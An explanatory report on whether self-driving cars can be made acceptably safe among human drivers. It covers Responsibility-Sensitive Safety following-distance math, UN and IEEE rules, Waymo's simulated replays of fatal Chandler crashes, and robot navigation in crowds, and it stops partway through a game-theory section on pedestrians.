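# Self-driving cars among human drivers: whether they can be made acceptably safe, and the case for limiting human driving or equipping the road

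## The argument and the terms it uses

A self-driving car drives itself, with no human ready to take over, under conditions its makers have stated in advance. Companies run such cars as taxis in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas, where they share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Since the mid-2010s, engineers, executives and at least one philosopher have disagreed about whether this can work. Some argue that human drivers are too unpredictable for any machine to be acceptably safe among them, so cities will have to keep human drivers off some roads or rebuild the roads to suit the machines. Others reply that a self-driving car is not much use unless it can cope with streets as they are.

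### Levels, domains and radio links

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 car steers and brakes while a human watches the road. A Level 3 car drives itself for long stretches but may hand control back to the human, and the handover is a weak point. In his 2015 essay *Driving in the Networked Age*, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman cites a Stanford finding that drivers who resume control need ten seconds to drive as well as a drunk driver and sixty to recover fully.

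A Level 4 car needs no human on standby. It does all the driving within its operational design domain, the set of places, roads, speeds and weather its makers built it for, and it brings itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. The driverless taxis now on the road are Level 4 cars, and in this report "self-driving car" means a Level 4 car. A Level 5 car would not be limited to particular places or conditions. The software entrepreneur Brad Templeton, in *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure*, calls Level 5 "an aspirational science-fiction goal" and thinks the scale is a poor taxonomy because the main difference between cars is which roads they can handle.

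Mixed traffic means self-driving cars and human-driven vehicles using the same lanes. V2I (vehicle-to-infrastructure) means radio messages between a vehicle and fixed roadside equipment, such as a traffic signal that transmits its colour. V2X covers messages between a vehicle and anything else, including other vehicles. These links can expand a car's operational design domain. A reader of Templeton's blog gives the example of a street that a car cannot use around sunset, presumably because of glare, but could use if the traffic light were connected.

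### The argument, step by step

1. Human drivers behave in ways that nobody can fully predict.
2. Some of the crashes they cause are crashes that no other car, however good, could avoid.
3. Society will not accept the crashes that remain.
4. So self-driving cars must fail in practice, unless human drivers leave the road or the road changes.

"Fail in practice" means that regulators withdraw permission or passengers stay away, even if the cars work well as machines. The claims about unpredictable drivers and unavoidable crashes concern traffic, and engineers can test them. Someone could agree with all of them and still reject the claim about public acceptance.

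The conclusion also depends on an assumption that is not among the four steps. Removing human drivers, or changing the road, would have to prevent enough of the remaining crashes to satisfy the public. That is far from obvious, because a city street with no human drivers still has pedestrians, cyclists and dogs on it.

### Three meanings of "full safety"

People who say that self-driving cars can never be fully safe may be using any of three standards: no crashes at all, no crashes that the car causes, or far fewer crashes than human drivers have. Some notation helps show how much the argument depends on which standard they mean.

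Let *a* be the rate, per million miles, of crashes that a self-driving fleet starts. Let *b* be the rate of crashes that involve the fleet but that somebody or something else starts. The sum *a* + *b* is the fleet's crash involvement. Let *h* be the human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads.

| Standard | Condition |
|---|---|
| No crashes at all | *a* + *b* = 0 |
| No crashes the car causes | *a* = 0 |
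| Far fewer crashes than human drivers have | *a* + *b* ≤ *kh*, with *k* well below 1 |

If some crashes are truly unavoidable, then *b* cannot fall below some floor *b*₀, which in mixed traffic is greater than zero.

That floor makes "no crashes at all" impossible. Some companies have set themselves this target anyway. Hoffman cites the German supplier Continental, which declared that it would produce driverless cars with a "zero-percent accident rate". He thinks the ambition is misguided, since trees will fall and hillsides will slide onto roads even where every car drives itself. He is right, and this is a bigger problem for the argument than for the cars. If the standard is zero crashes, a road without human drivers fails it too, as do separate lanes and roadside radios, so the argument would prove that no road traffic can be safe enough.

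Human unpredictability does not matter under the standard "no crashes the car causes", because *b* does not appear in the condition. According to Hoffman, Google's test cars already met this standard in 2015, having driven nearly two million miles with eleven minor accidents, none of them the cars' fault. But the standard is weak, because passengers can also be hurt in crashes their car did not cause. In late 2017 a human driver in Las Vegas backed into a driverless shuttle bus. Jalopnik's *What If Autonomous Cars Just Never Happen?*, a sceptical essay from the following weeks, blames the human driver but criticises the bus for not backing out of the way as a competent driver would have.

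If the standard is "far fewer crashes than human drivers have", the argument succeeds only when the unavoidable crashes alone exceed what the public will tolerate, that is, when *b*₀ > *kh*. We can estimate *a*, *b* and *h* from crash records, but not *k*, which depends on what people will put up with. When Hoffman wrote, about 33,000 people a year were dying on American roads. He asks us to suppose that the whole country switched to driverless cars and 20,000 people died in the first year. That would be the largest annual fall in American road deaths ever, with *k* at about 0.6, but he expects that people would still describe it as an epidemic of "robot car carnage".

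Targets of this kind also need a unit. Hoffman mentions a proposal that the cars should operate without crashing 99.99 percent of the time. If this is applied to miles, it would permit one crash every 10,000 miles. Hoffman's figure for human drivers is 189 crashes per 100 million miles, or one about every 530,000 miles, so the proposed standard would allow about fifty times as many crashes per mile as human drivers have.

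### Who has argued for it

The best-known line comes from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla. At a conference of the chipmaker Nvidia on 17 March 2015, he said that in the distant future "people may outlaw driving cars because it's too dangerous" (Fortune, 2015), and he called the human-driven car a "two-ton death machine". Within hours he assured people on Twitter that Tesla favoured their right to drive and always would (Korosec, 2015, *Elon Musk*). In another follow-up message, he repeated that the public might outlaw human driving once self-driving cars were safer, but added "Hopefully not" (CIO, *Tesla's Elon Musk says driving may someday be illegal*).

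Musk's view reverses the order of events in the four-step argument above. He expected self-driving cars to become safer than human-driven cars while sharing the road with them, and thought a ban on human driving might follow from that success. In the four-step argument, self-driving cars cannot succeed until the human drivers have gone.

Hoffman, who took up Musk's remark in the same year, comes closer to the argument. Stefan Heck, the founder of a company developing the technology, had told him that people behave unpredictably around driverless cars because they have so little experience of them, and that accidents might rise when the cars first arrived. Hoffman therefore wanted to keep mixed traffic to a minimum. He wanted cities to reserve some streets or whole downtowns for driverless cars, and to link the cars by radio to traffic signals and roadside cameras. He thus supports both limiting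 human driving and equipping the road, but not on the grounds that driverless cars cannot be made acceptably safe among human drivers. He expected the cars to reduce deaths a great deal in any case, and much of his enthusiasm was for the billions of hours that people would no longer spend driving.

Writers usually trace the case for changing the road to Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, and his March 2016 *Wired* column, "Self-Driving Cars Won't Work Until We Change Our Roads—And Attitudes". The column is milder than its headline, and Ng called the changes to infrastructure "modest". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Baidu wants a shift in how we think about self-driving cars*, Ng thought that computers would drive differently from people for the near future and would not be able to handle roadworks or police officers directing traffic. He proposed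 that construction crews file their plans in advance and that people directing traffic use an app or a wireless beacon to signal to the cars. Templeton's list of the proposals adds better lane markings and a more reliable way for cars to determine the state of a traffic light.

Two years later, Ng asked more of people, writing in *Self-driving cars are here* that a self-driving car's safety depends partly on how those around it behave. The essay announced a service in Frisco, Texas, by the start-up Drive.ai. The company painted its cars bright orange so that everyone would recognise them, fitted outside panels as a substitute for eye contact, kept to a small mapped area and promised training for the community. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution quotes his advice to the public: "Please be lawful and please be considerate".

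The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, found this absurd. If governments could get everyone to behave better by asking, he replied, they should do it today and save the 35,000 people who die on American roads each year, without waiting for new technology. People still drive drunk although it is already illegal. His objection works against Ng's appeal to good manners but not against beacons and roadworks databases, which don't require everyone to behave better. Brooks also doubts that self-driving cars will mix easily with human drivers. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People*, he expects fully self-driving cars to arrive eventually, after unforeseen consequences have delayed them by many years. He also points out that driverless trains mostly run behind glass walls and platform doors, on tracks that cross no other route.

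Templeton objects to the whole approach. His "first law of robocars" is that you do not change the infrastructure. A car that depends on altered roads can drive only on those roads, and its makers have to wait for local governments, which move very slowly, while software improves fast. He also sees a political danger. Once people begin to say that the cars are unsafe without some roadside standard, the cars lose access to every road that lacks it. His argument is strongest against changes that a car needs to drive at all. A change that merely helps, like the traffic light at sunset, can be made one junction at a time.

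A sceptical Jalopnik essay goes further, raising the possibility that self-driving and human-driven cars may never be able to mix. If dedicated lanes had to have physical barriers, it says, "We'd basically be building a new train system at that point." Dedicated lanes were not a new idea, as American engineers had pursued automated highways in the 1990s. The essay also objects to banning human driving, because a ban would fall hardest on people who cannot afford to replace their cars. It suggests that governments might save more lives by spending the money on bad intersections and undivided two-lane roads.

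### Enveloping

The philosopher Luciano Floridi has described the most general version of the idea of changing the road, which he calls "enveloping". To envelop a task is to fit the surroundings to the machine's limited abilities. The word comes from industrial robotics, where a robot's envelope is the three-dimensional space within which it can work successfully. Floridi was using the term by 2013, in a recorded lecture, and set the idea out in Floridi (2019), *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*. A dishwasher is an example, since engineers built a waterproof box in which spraying hot water is enough to clean plates, rather than an android that washes them at a sink.

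This idea depends on a distinction between difficulty and complexity. A task is difficult if it takes skill, as tying shoelaces does, and complex if it takes many steps of computation, as chess does. Machines cope well with complexity but badly with difficulty. Enveloping reduces the skill a machine needs, though it may give the machine far more to compute. Floridi writes that driverless cars will become a commodity on the day "we can successfully envelop the environment around them". He finds a driverless airport shuttle plausible because an airport is a controlled place. He does not expect a driverless vehicle to replace the school bus in his village, where the driver has to manage snow and country lanes with no signal.

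Floridi allows that a more capable machine needs less enveloping, so the choice between changing the car and changing the road is a matter of degree. An operational design domain is a light envelope, since the company picks suitable streets and leaves them as they are. The detailed maps that Templeton recommends are another, made of data at a fraction of the cost of roadworks. Orange paint and beacons envelop the car a little more, and a fenced lane does so nearly as fully as a dishwasher envelops its machinery. Floridi's forecast has held up less well than his concept, at least on city streets, since driverless taxis have spread through large American cities with maps and chosen domains, without anyone rebuilding the roads.

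### Where driverless cars run at the end of 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest operator in the United States, and its crash rates so far are below those of human drivers. It keeps its fleet sizes by city to itself. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reproduces Bloomberg's estimates for 1 September 2026:

| Metropolitan area | Vehicles | Service area (km²) |
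|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 |
| Austin (through Uber) | over 300 | over 390 |
| Atlanta (through Uber) | over 200 | over 260 |
| Miami | over 200 | 260 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 155 |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 |
| Orlando | over 50 | 150 |
| Houston | over 50 | 130 |

Waymo had dozens of cars each in San Antonio and Denver. It had only just opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its total to 14 cities by the count in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Las Vegas followed in mid-September (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*). In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) of coverage across five of its existing areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds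 nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Waymo's whole fleet had about 4,000 vehicles in October. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) mentions an intermediate target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox compete with Waymo in the United States, and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in China.

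Europe is further behind. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers in London in September 2026, but these are not yet Level 4 self-driving cars. Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows a human at the wheel with hands ready to intervene, and Wayve (2026) describes the rides as "supervised". Waymo had planned to start a commercial service in London that month but had no permit by mid-September.

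All these American taxis drive in mixed traffic, where humans drive nearly every other vehicle. Hoffman put the number of licensed drivers in the United States at 210 million. Even if Waymo reaches 20,000 vehicles, it will have about one for every 10,000 of those drivers.

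## Crashes that no car can avoid

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars close in front, behind and on both sides, has no way to escape if one of them drives into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, use this example to show that nobody can guarantee that a self-driving car will never be in a crash. All three worked at Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers. They call an action "absolutely safe" if no accident can follow from it at any later time, and the boxed-in car has no such action. Its designers can't make it avoid these positions without keeping it parked, because they occur on every highway with more than two lanes.

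The point is hard to dispute. It establishes the second step of the four-step argument, that the car cannot prevent some crashes, but not how many such crashes there are.

### A promise not to cause crashes

The Mobileye engineers instead propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for driving. A car that follows them should never cause a crash, and should leave enough margin to absorb reasonable mistakes by other people. The idea comes from the "duty of care" in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when they do things that could hurt others. Nobody could drive if they had to prepare for the worst that everybody else might do, so drivers assume a reasonable worst case, which RSS defines in numbers.

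The car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where it cannot see far. If it can avoid an accident without causing another, it must do so, no matter who made the mistake.

The engineers wanted a proof because they did not believe test mileage could provide the evidence. They estimate that human driving causes one fatal accident per million hours, and assume society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. To test such a claim at 30 miles an hour, a fleet would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and they think any change to the planning software would mean starting again. A short run without deaths proves little because, as they show, a car that kills someone once in *N* hours on average has at least a 13 percent chance of getting through *N* hours of testing without killing anyone.

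The factor of a thousand is a guess based on airbags and aviation standards, not on any study of the public. It also fits poorly with the aim of RSS, which is mainly to limit the crashes that the fleet causes. If the public wanted a thousandfold cut in all road deaths, and more than one in a thousand of today's fatal crashes would be beyond a self-driving car's control, RSS could not meet that demand even if it worked perfectly.

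### The safe following distance

The simplest RSS rule sets how far a car must stay behind the car in front. The distance is based on a worst case in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it is likely to. The rear car takes a moment to respond and may be speeding up during that moment. It then brakes, but more gently than the front car, until both have stopped.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
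|---|---|---|
| v_r | speed of the rear car | 15 m/s |
| v_f | speed of the front car | 15 m/s |
| ρ | response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | the most the rear car may accelerate during its response time | 2 m/s² |
| b_min | the least the rear car will brake after that | 4 m/s² |
| b_max | the hardest braking the rear car expects from the front car | 8 m/s² |

(Here a and b stand for acceleration and braking, not for the crash rates of the previous section.)

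A car that brakes steadily from speed v at a rate b travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The front car therefore travels v_f²/(2b_max). The rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½aρ² during its response time, by the end of which its speed has risen to v_r + ρa. Braking from that speed takes another (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min). The gap between the cars has to make up the difference:

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max))

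The "max" is needed because the difference is negative when the front car is much faster, and then any gap is large enough. Comparing the two stopping points is sufficient because the rear car brakes more gently than the front car. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster and the gap shrinks until both cars stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both have stopped.

With the values in the table, the front car stops in 225/16 ≈ 14.1 metres. The rear car needs 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 = 39.75 metres to stop. The safe distance is the difference, about 25.7 metres, or a gap of 1.7 seconds at 54 km/h.

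RSS classes the situation as dangerous whenever the gap falls below the safe distance. The rear car must then start braking at b_min or harder by the end of its response time, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. It must not set off from a standstill while the gap is too short. Each dangerous spell starts from a gap just long enough for the rear car to stop, so no spell can end in a collision. By induction, the rear car will never run into the one in front, provided that the front car doesn't brake harder than b_max or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used KeYmaera X, a program that checks such proofs, to prove that no collisions occur along the lane.

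If every road user followed the rules and stayed within the theory's assumptions, there would be no accidents, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia". This is the theory's best support for taking human drivers off the road, though pedestrians and cyclists would have to follow the rules too.

### Why the rule cannot stop a tailgater

The rule applies only to the car behind. A self-driving car can keep the required 25.7 metres from the car ahead while a human driver follows 10 metres behind it. Suppose both are travelling at 15 m/s when a child runs out and the self-driving car brakes at 8 m/s². If the human takes one second to react and then brakes just as hard, the human's car will still hit the self-driving car while moving 8 m/s (about 29 km/h) faster than it. The self-driving car's passengers may get whiplash even though their car did nothing wrong.

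Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider also giving the front car a duty to speed up a little when somebody approaches fast from behind. They reject this because the car might then have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead at once. If only the rear car has a duty, the software can work out a limit for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest. This takes little computation, and the proof still holds.

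A front car can still reduce the risk of being hit from behind by leaving a longer gap ahead than the rule demands, which often lets it brake more gently. In the example, if it had needed to brake at only 4 m/s², the human behind, with the same one-second delay, would have stopped in time. This doesn't help when the child is close or when the car is already stopped at a red light.

### Sensor errors and the choice of braking values

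The proof covers the car's decisions and assumes that the car has seen everything that matters and that its brakes work. A car that never notices a motorcycle will not keep a safe distance from it. The Mobileye engineers' answer is to build at least two independent sensing subsystems, so that one can catch what the other misses, and to test each on recorded data. If each made a dangerous error about once in 30,000 hours, both would err in the same hour about once in a billion hours. An engineer can check a rate of one in 30,000 hours with a dataset of affordable size.

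The multiplication is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. Heavy rain can impair a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, so the real figure could be much worse. This seriously weakens the case for the whole car, but it doesn't affect the proof about the car's decisions.

Choosing the braking values is a harder problem for the proof, because the rear car cannot know how good the front car's brakes are. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 11.25 metres, and a rear car that brakes only at the minimum rate will hit it at about 17 km/h. A real car would usually brake harder than the minimum and might well avoid the crash, but this is no longer guaranteed. Designers could assume stronger brakes, but the car would then have to leave a larger gap. If they assumed that everything ahead could stop instantly, the car would need the full 39.75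 metres and would hold up everyone behind it on a busy road.

The engineers reply that regulators should choose the values, because choosing them means deciding what drivers are entitled to expect of each other. They would allow different values for robots and humans, and for snow and dry roads. This seems right. Human drivers make the same compromise every day without knowing what values they have picked. But it means that "the car will never cause a crash" is true only relative to the values someone has chosen.

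RSS can also assign responsibility badly when a driver departs from the prescribed response and other people benefit, as *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out. An example would be a driver who closes up on the car in front to let an ambulance past. The paper's own measure of responsibility is how much each road user's movement reduces the moves open to others. How responsibility is assigned matters more to insurers and courts than to engineers, since the safe distance prevents the same collisions whoever is blamed.

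### What a car may assume about other people

Standards bodies have addressed what drivers may expect of each other, but mostly without settling the numbers. In 2022 the engineers' association IEEE published standard 2846, which lists the minimum assumptions that a self-driving car's safety model must make about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of others in common driving scenarios. The assumptions are limits on movement, such as how hard a car ahead might brake. They cover pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles, whether a human or a machine is driving. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the aim is to let the car drive sensibly "without unnecessarily constraining its behavior". A 2024 companion guide explains how to find suitable values and ranges, but IEEE warns that following it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. IEEE has since approved an amendment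 to the standard, IEEE 2846a-2025.

UN Regulation 157, from 2021, covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system for motorways. It forbids the system to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To decide what counts as preventable, an annex describes two computer models of a "competent and careful" human driver, which apply when another car cuts in, the car ahead swerves away to reveal something slower, or the car ahead brakes. If the model driver would have avoided the crash, the automated system must avoid it too. Otherwise, as *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains, the system can only reduce the severity.

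The regulation also sets a minimum following gap, which rises from 1.5 seconds at 50 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h in the copy on the legal database Lexploria. At the 54 km/h of the worked example, that gives about 23 metres, close to the 25.7 metres from RSS. Unlike the RSS distance, the UN minimum depends only on the car's own speed, so it is the same whether the car ahead is cruising or already slowing down.

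Sometimes a human driver breaks these assumptions, for instance by swerving into a gap so short that the model driver could not have reacted in time. Under the regulation, a crash then no longer counts as a failure of the self-driving car. The RSS proof no longer applies either, because one of its premises is false. The car still has to brake and reduce the impact as much as it can.

Which crashes count as preventable also depends heavily on the model driver used for comparison. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* ran both UN models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. One of the models generally braked later than the human drivers had, and it crashed in three cases where they had avoided a collision. Some of this difference is due to selection, since the sample included only events in which the humans had avoided a crash. Even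 so, the model is meant to represent careful driving, and a regulator who relied on it would excuse automated cars for crashes that ordinary drivers can avoid.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving in general, with support from the European Union, the United States, China, Japan and others. The rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 (law firm Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*), and they cover Levels 3 to 5. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can adopt or ignore.

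The new rules mainly changed how a manufacturer proves its case. The system must still perform at least as well as a competent human driver, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. But the rules no longer rely on fixed tests. The manufacturer now writes a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, and keeps monitoring the cars after it has sold them. Under the draft of January 2026, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and where it cannot avoid one it "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The draft set no numerical thresholds, so the Mobileye engineers' request that regulators choose the values remains largely unanswered, and each manufacturer has to defend the values it chooses.

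Governments and industry were still arguing over the details in the weeks before the vote. Britain, whose own law uses a similar standard, proposed that manufacturers explain how they interpret the "competent and careful driver" standard and be allowed to use a model driver or some other approach (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). SAE wanted a root-cause analysis of every collision during approval testing, with proof of a remedy if the system had helped to cause it (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Another proposal would remove "collision" from the examples of a failure to meet the requirements, on the grounds that some collisions are unavoidable, such as when someone suddenly appears in the car's path (GlobalAutoRegs). The UN working group has the standard on its agenda again for its meeting in The Hague from 7 December 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs).

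### Fatal crashes in Chandler, replayed

This theory doesn't show how often a good self-driving car would face a crash it could not avoid. Waymo tried to find out before it had many cars on the road. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) took every fatal crash between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix where the company ran driverless taxis, and simulated what would have happened if Waymo's software had been driving.

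There were 107 such crashes, of which 91 had usable records. The team left out vehicles the software was not built to drive, such as motorcycles and lorries, and roads that Waymo had not suitably mapped or that had speed limits above 45 miles an hour. This left 72 crashes, with 91 cars to replace one at a time. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who wanted the results or why.

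The study classed each car as an initiator or a responder. The initiator is the road user who makes the first surprising move, such as turning left across oncoming traffic, and the responder is the one who has to react. These roles do not imply legal fault, although most initiators had run red lights, failed to give way or drifted out of their lanes.

A simulated car that kept to the speed limit might have reached the junction a few seconds later than the original car and missed the crash by luck, so the team started it where the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. The other vehicle kept going, even where its real driver had braked. The team ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

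| Role of the simulated Waymo car | Cars | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks, because software that obeys the rules of the road will hardly ever repeat crashes that came from breaking them. In one crash illustrated in Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), for example, the original driver had been speeding and had run a red light, and the simulated car did neither. The sample also contained only crashes that humans had already had, so the simulation could not reveal new kinds of crash that the software might initiate.

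The responder results are more relevant to unavoidable crashes. The simulated car avoided all ten pedestrians who had crossed or walked in its path without right of way, and all three cyclists. In 20 of the 32 crashes it avoided as responder, ordinary defensive driving was enough, with no emergency manoeuvre. In the four crashes it made milder but did not prevent, another vehicle turned left across its path too late for it to stop. The benefit varied a lot. In one case the software cut the impact speed from 39 to 13 miles an hour and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11 percent to 0.7 percent. In another, where the turning vehicle was a motorcycle, the risk fell only from 48 to 37 percent.

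In all three crashes that did not change, the simulated car was hit from behind. It was waiting at a red light in one, moving off on green in another and driving at a steady speed in the third. RSS requires nothing of a car hit by a tailgater, as in these crashes, because there is so little that car can do.

Across both roles, 7 of the 91 simulated cars (about 8 percent) still crashed, and a human driver or rider had started all seven crashes. In this sample, then, some crashes were unavoidable and human drivers caused them, as the four-step argument holds, but they were a small part of the total. The figure is only a rough guide, because Waymo was testing its own product on a small sample from one suburb, with a single reconstruction of each crash from police records. Scanlon and colleagues warn against treating the results as a full estimate of the effect on safety.

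### Comparison with a driver who never looks away

Many of the original drivers in Chandler had been drunk or otherwise impaired, so beating them is a low bar. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) compared the software with a stricter benchmark, a model of a sober human who is always looking at the danger as it develops. The benchmark is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". They acknowledge that no such person exists, since everybody looks away sometimes.

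They used the 16 responder cases in which Waymo's car had needed emergency braking or steering, and left out the rear-end collisions because no driver in front could have prevented them. The model driver approached each conflict at the same speed and in the same position as the Waymo car, so the comparison measured only the emergency reaction.

| In 16 conflicts | Waymo software | Always-attentive driver |
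|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The software did slightly better than the ideal human: it could not avoid four of these crashes, compared with six for the human. Whether a crash is unavoidable therefore depends on the driver. Most of the software's advantage over the real drivers of Chandler seems to come from paying attention and driving sensibly beforehand, and a perfectly attentive human would share a good part of it. Better sensors or quicker braking could reduce the number of crashes the software cannot avoid, though not to zero while people turn across traffic at the last moment.

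The NIEON study criticises the sort of fixed reaction time that UN Regulation 157 relies on. People react faster when a danger develops quickly than when it develops slowly, so one number cannot fit every event. Waymo's model, fitted to real crashes and near-crashes, varies the reaction time with the situation. A regulator might still prefer a cruder benchmark that no manufacturer had designed for itself.

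Waymo later built a much larger set of emergencies in which its cars were the responders. *Collision Avoidance Testing* describes how Waymo drew them from human crash data, its own test driving and expert knowledge of the places where it operates, and applied them to its services in San Francisco and Phoenix. Simulation was the best evidence available when the fleet was small. In 2019 Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles on public roads without a high-severity crash, but human drivers would have had few over the same distance. The fleet has since driven far enough for its actual crashes to be better evidence than simulated ones.

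## Predicting and negotiating with human drivers

Most encounters on the road are slower than the Chandler crashes, in which one road user had already made a mistake and the other had a moment to react. For example, two cars reach a junction without signals at the same time, or a driver wants to merge and hopes that somebody will make room. In these situations, a self-driving car and the people around it each have to predict what the other will do.

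Philosophers who study mixed traffic argue that self-driving cars and people have trouble predicting each other because they drive differently. Engineers design self-driving cars to find the best combination of safety, fuel use and travel time, and to follow traffic rules strictly in most situations. People "satisfice", driving just well enough to get where they are going, and bend rules when it suits them. A self-driving car can judge a human driver only by outward signs such as speed and position, and nobody has established which values of these indicate a safe driver. Human drivers rely on habits they learned from other humans, so when the car ahead has a clear gap at a junction, the driver behind expects it to go and may hit it if it waits. Automated test cars had just under 20 crashes in 2015, mostly minor ones in which an ordinary car hit a slow-moving automated one from behind. These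 crashes are consistent with the philosophers' explanation, although people also run into the back of cars driven by humans.

On this view, clashing styles and unreliable expectations raise the risk of crashes, and there are three ways to reduce the mismatch:

- make self-driving cars behave more like human drivers;
- give up full automation in some situations and keep a human involved;
- make people drive more like machines, for instance with speed limiters and alcohol interlocks.

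Most of the debate has been about making self-driving cars drive more like humans. The philosophers object that many human habits are not worth copying. Speeding, for example, exposes other people to more risk than they have agreed to through their laws. Where human and automated driving differ, the philosophers would keep whichever is lawful and morally better and adapt the other to it, which would often mean changing how humans drive.

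Keeping a human involved is harder in a driverless taxi, but remote staff still help. According to a commentary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Waymo's cars seem to need remote assistance, which they would lose if wireless communications failed.

### When no path looks safe

A car that forecasts badly may crash or stop unnecessarily. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied the unnecessary stops in robots that move through crowds, and called this the "freezing robot" problem. The robot's planning software forecasts each person's path separately. The further ahead it forecasts, the less certain each forecast becomes, and the larger the area where that person might be. In a dense crowd these areas soon cover all the ground ahead. Every way forward then looks unsafe, so the robot stops or makes a detour, even though a usable path normally exists.

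Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows that better forecasts alone do not solve the problem. Suppose a robot can predict exactly where everyone would walk if it were not there, and a group comes towards it shoulder to shoulder. It finds no gap and has to go all the way round, though the people might well have let it through. The software needs to model how people respond to the robot as well as where they are heading.

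Trautman tested a robot over 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology at peak hours. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, software that expected people to make room did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. Software that did not account for this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

Merging into dense traffic is a similar problem. With the values from the RSS example in the previous section, a car joining a lane at 54 km/h needs about 26 metres of clear road ahead, and the car behind it needs the same. Including the car itself, the gap has to be about 56 metres long, or nearly four seconds of driving. Gaps that long are rare on busy roads. Human drivers merge anyway because they count on another driver to slow down.

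A self-driving car that relies on a forecast of what other drivers will do can crash if the forecast is wrong. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*, give the example of a car that treats a neighbour's staying in lane as certain and crashes when the neighbour changes lanes. Their software instead estimates the probability *p* that each nearby driver will make each of five moves: holding speed, speeding up, slowing down, and changing lane to the left or right. It measures the uncertainty of each forecast by its entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero when one move is certain and highest when all five are equally likely. It then adds up the entropies, giving closer vehicles more weight. This total sets how large a forecast error the software allows for, and in training it values each option by the worst case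 within that margin.

Cheng and colleagues found that extra caution under uncertainty made driving safer and more comfortable without slowing it down in simulated traffic with aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. The result is encouraging because such caution can also make a robot freeze. But simulated drivers behave only as they are programmed to.

### The game of chicken

A self-driving car can predict people's behaviour well and still lose out to them. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse what happens when a pedestrian and a self-driving car need the same piece of road. It models the encounter as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

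The table below gives an example with invented numbers, all in seconds of lost time so that delays and collisions are on the same scale. Waiting means losing five seconds, and a collision is as bad as losing 10,000. The first number in each cell is the pedestrian's result and the second is the car's.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | −5, −5 | −5, 0 |
| Pedestrian crosses | 0, −5 | −10,000, −10,000 |

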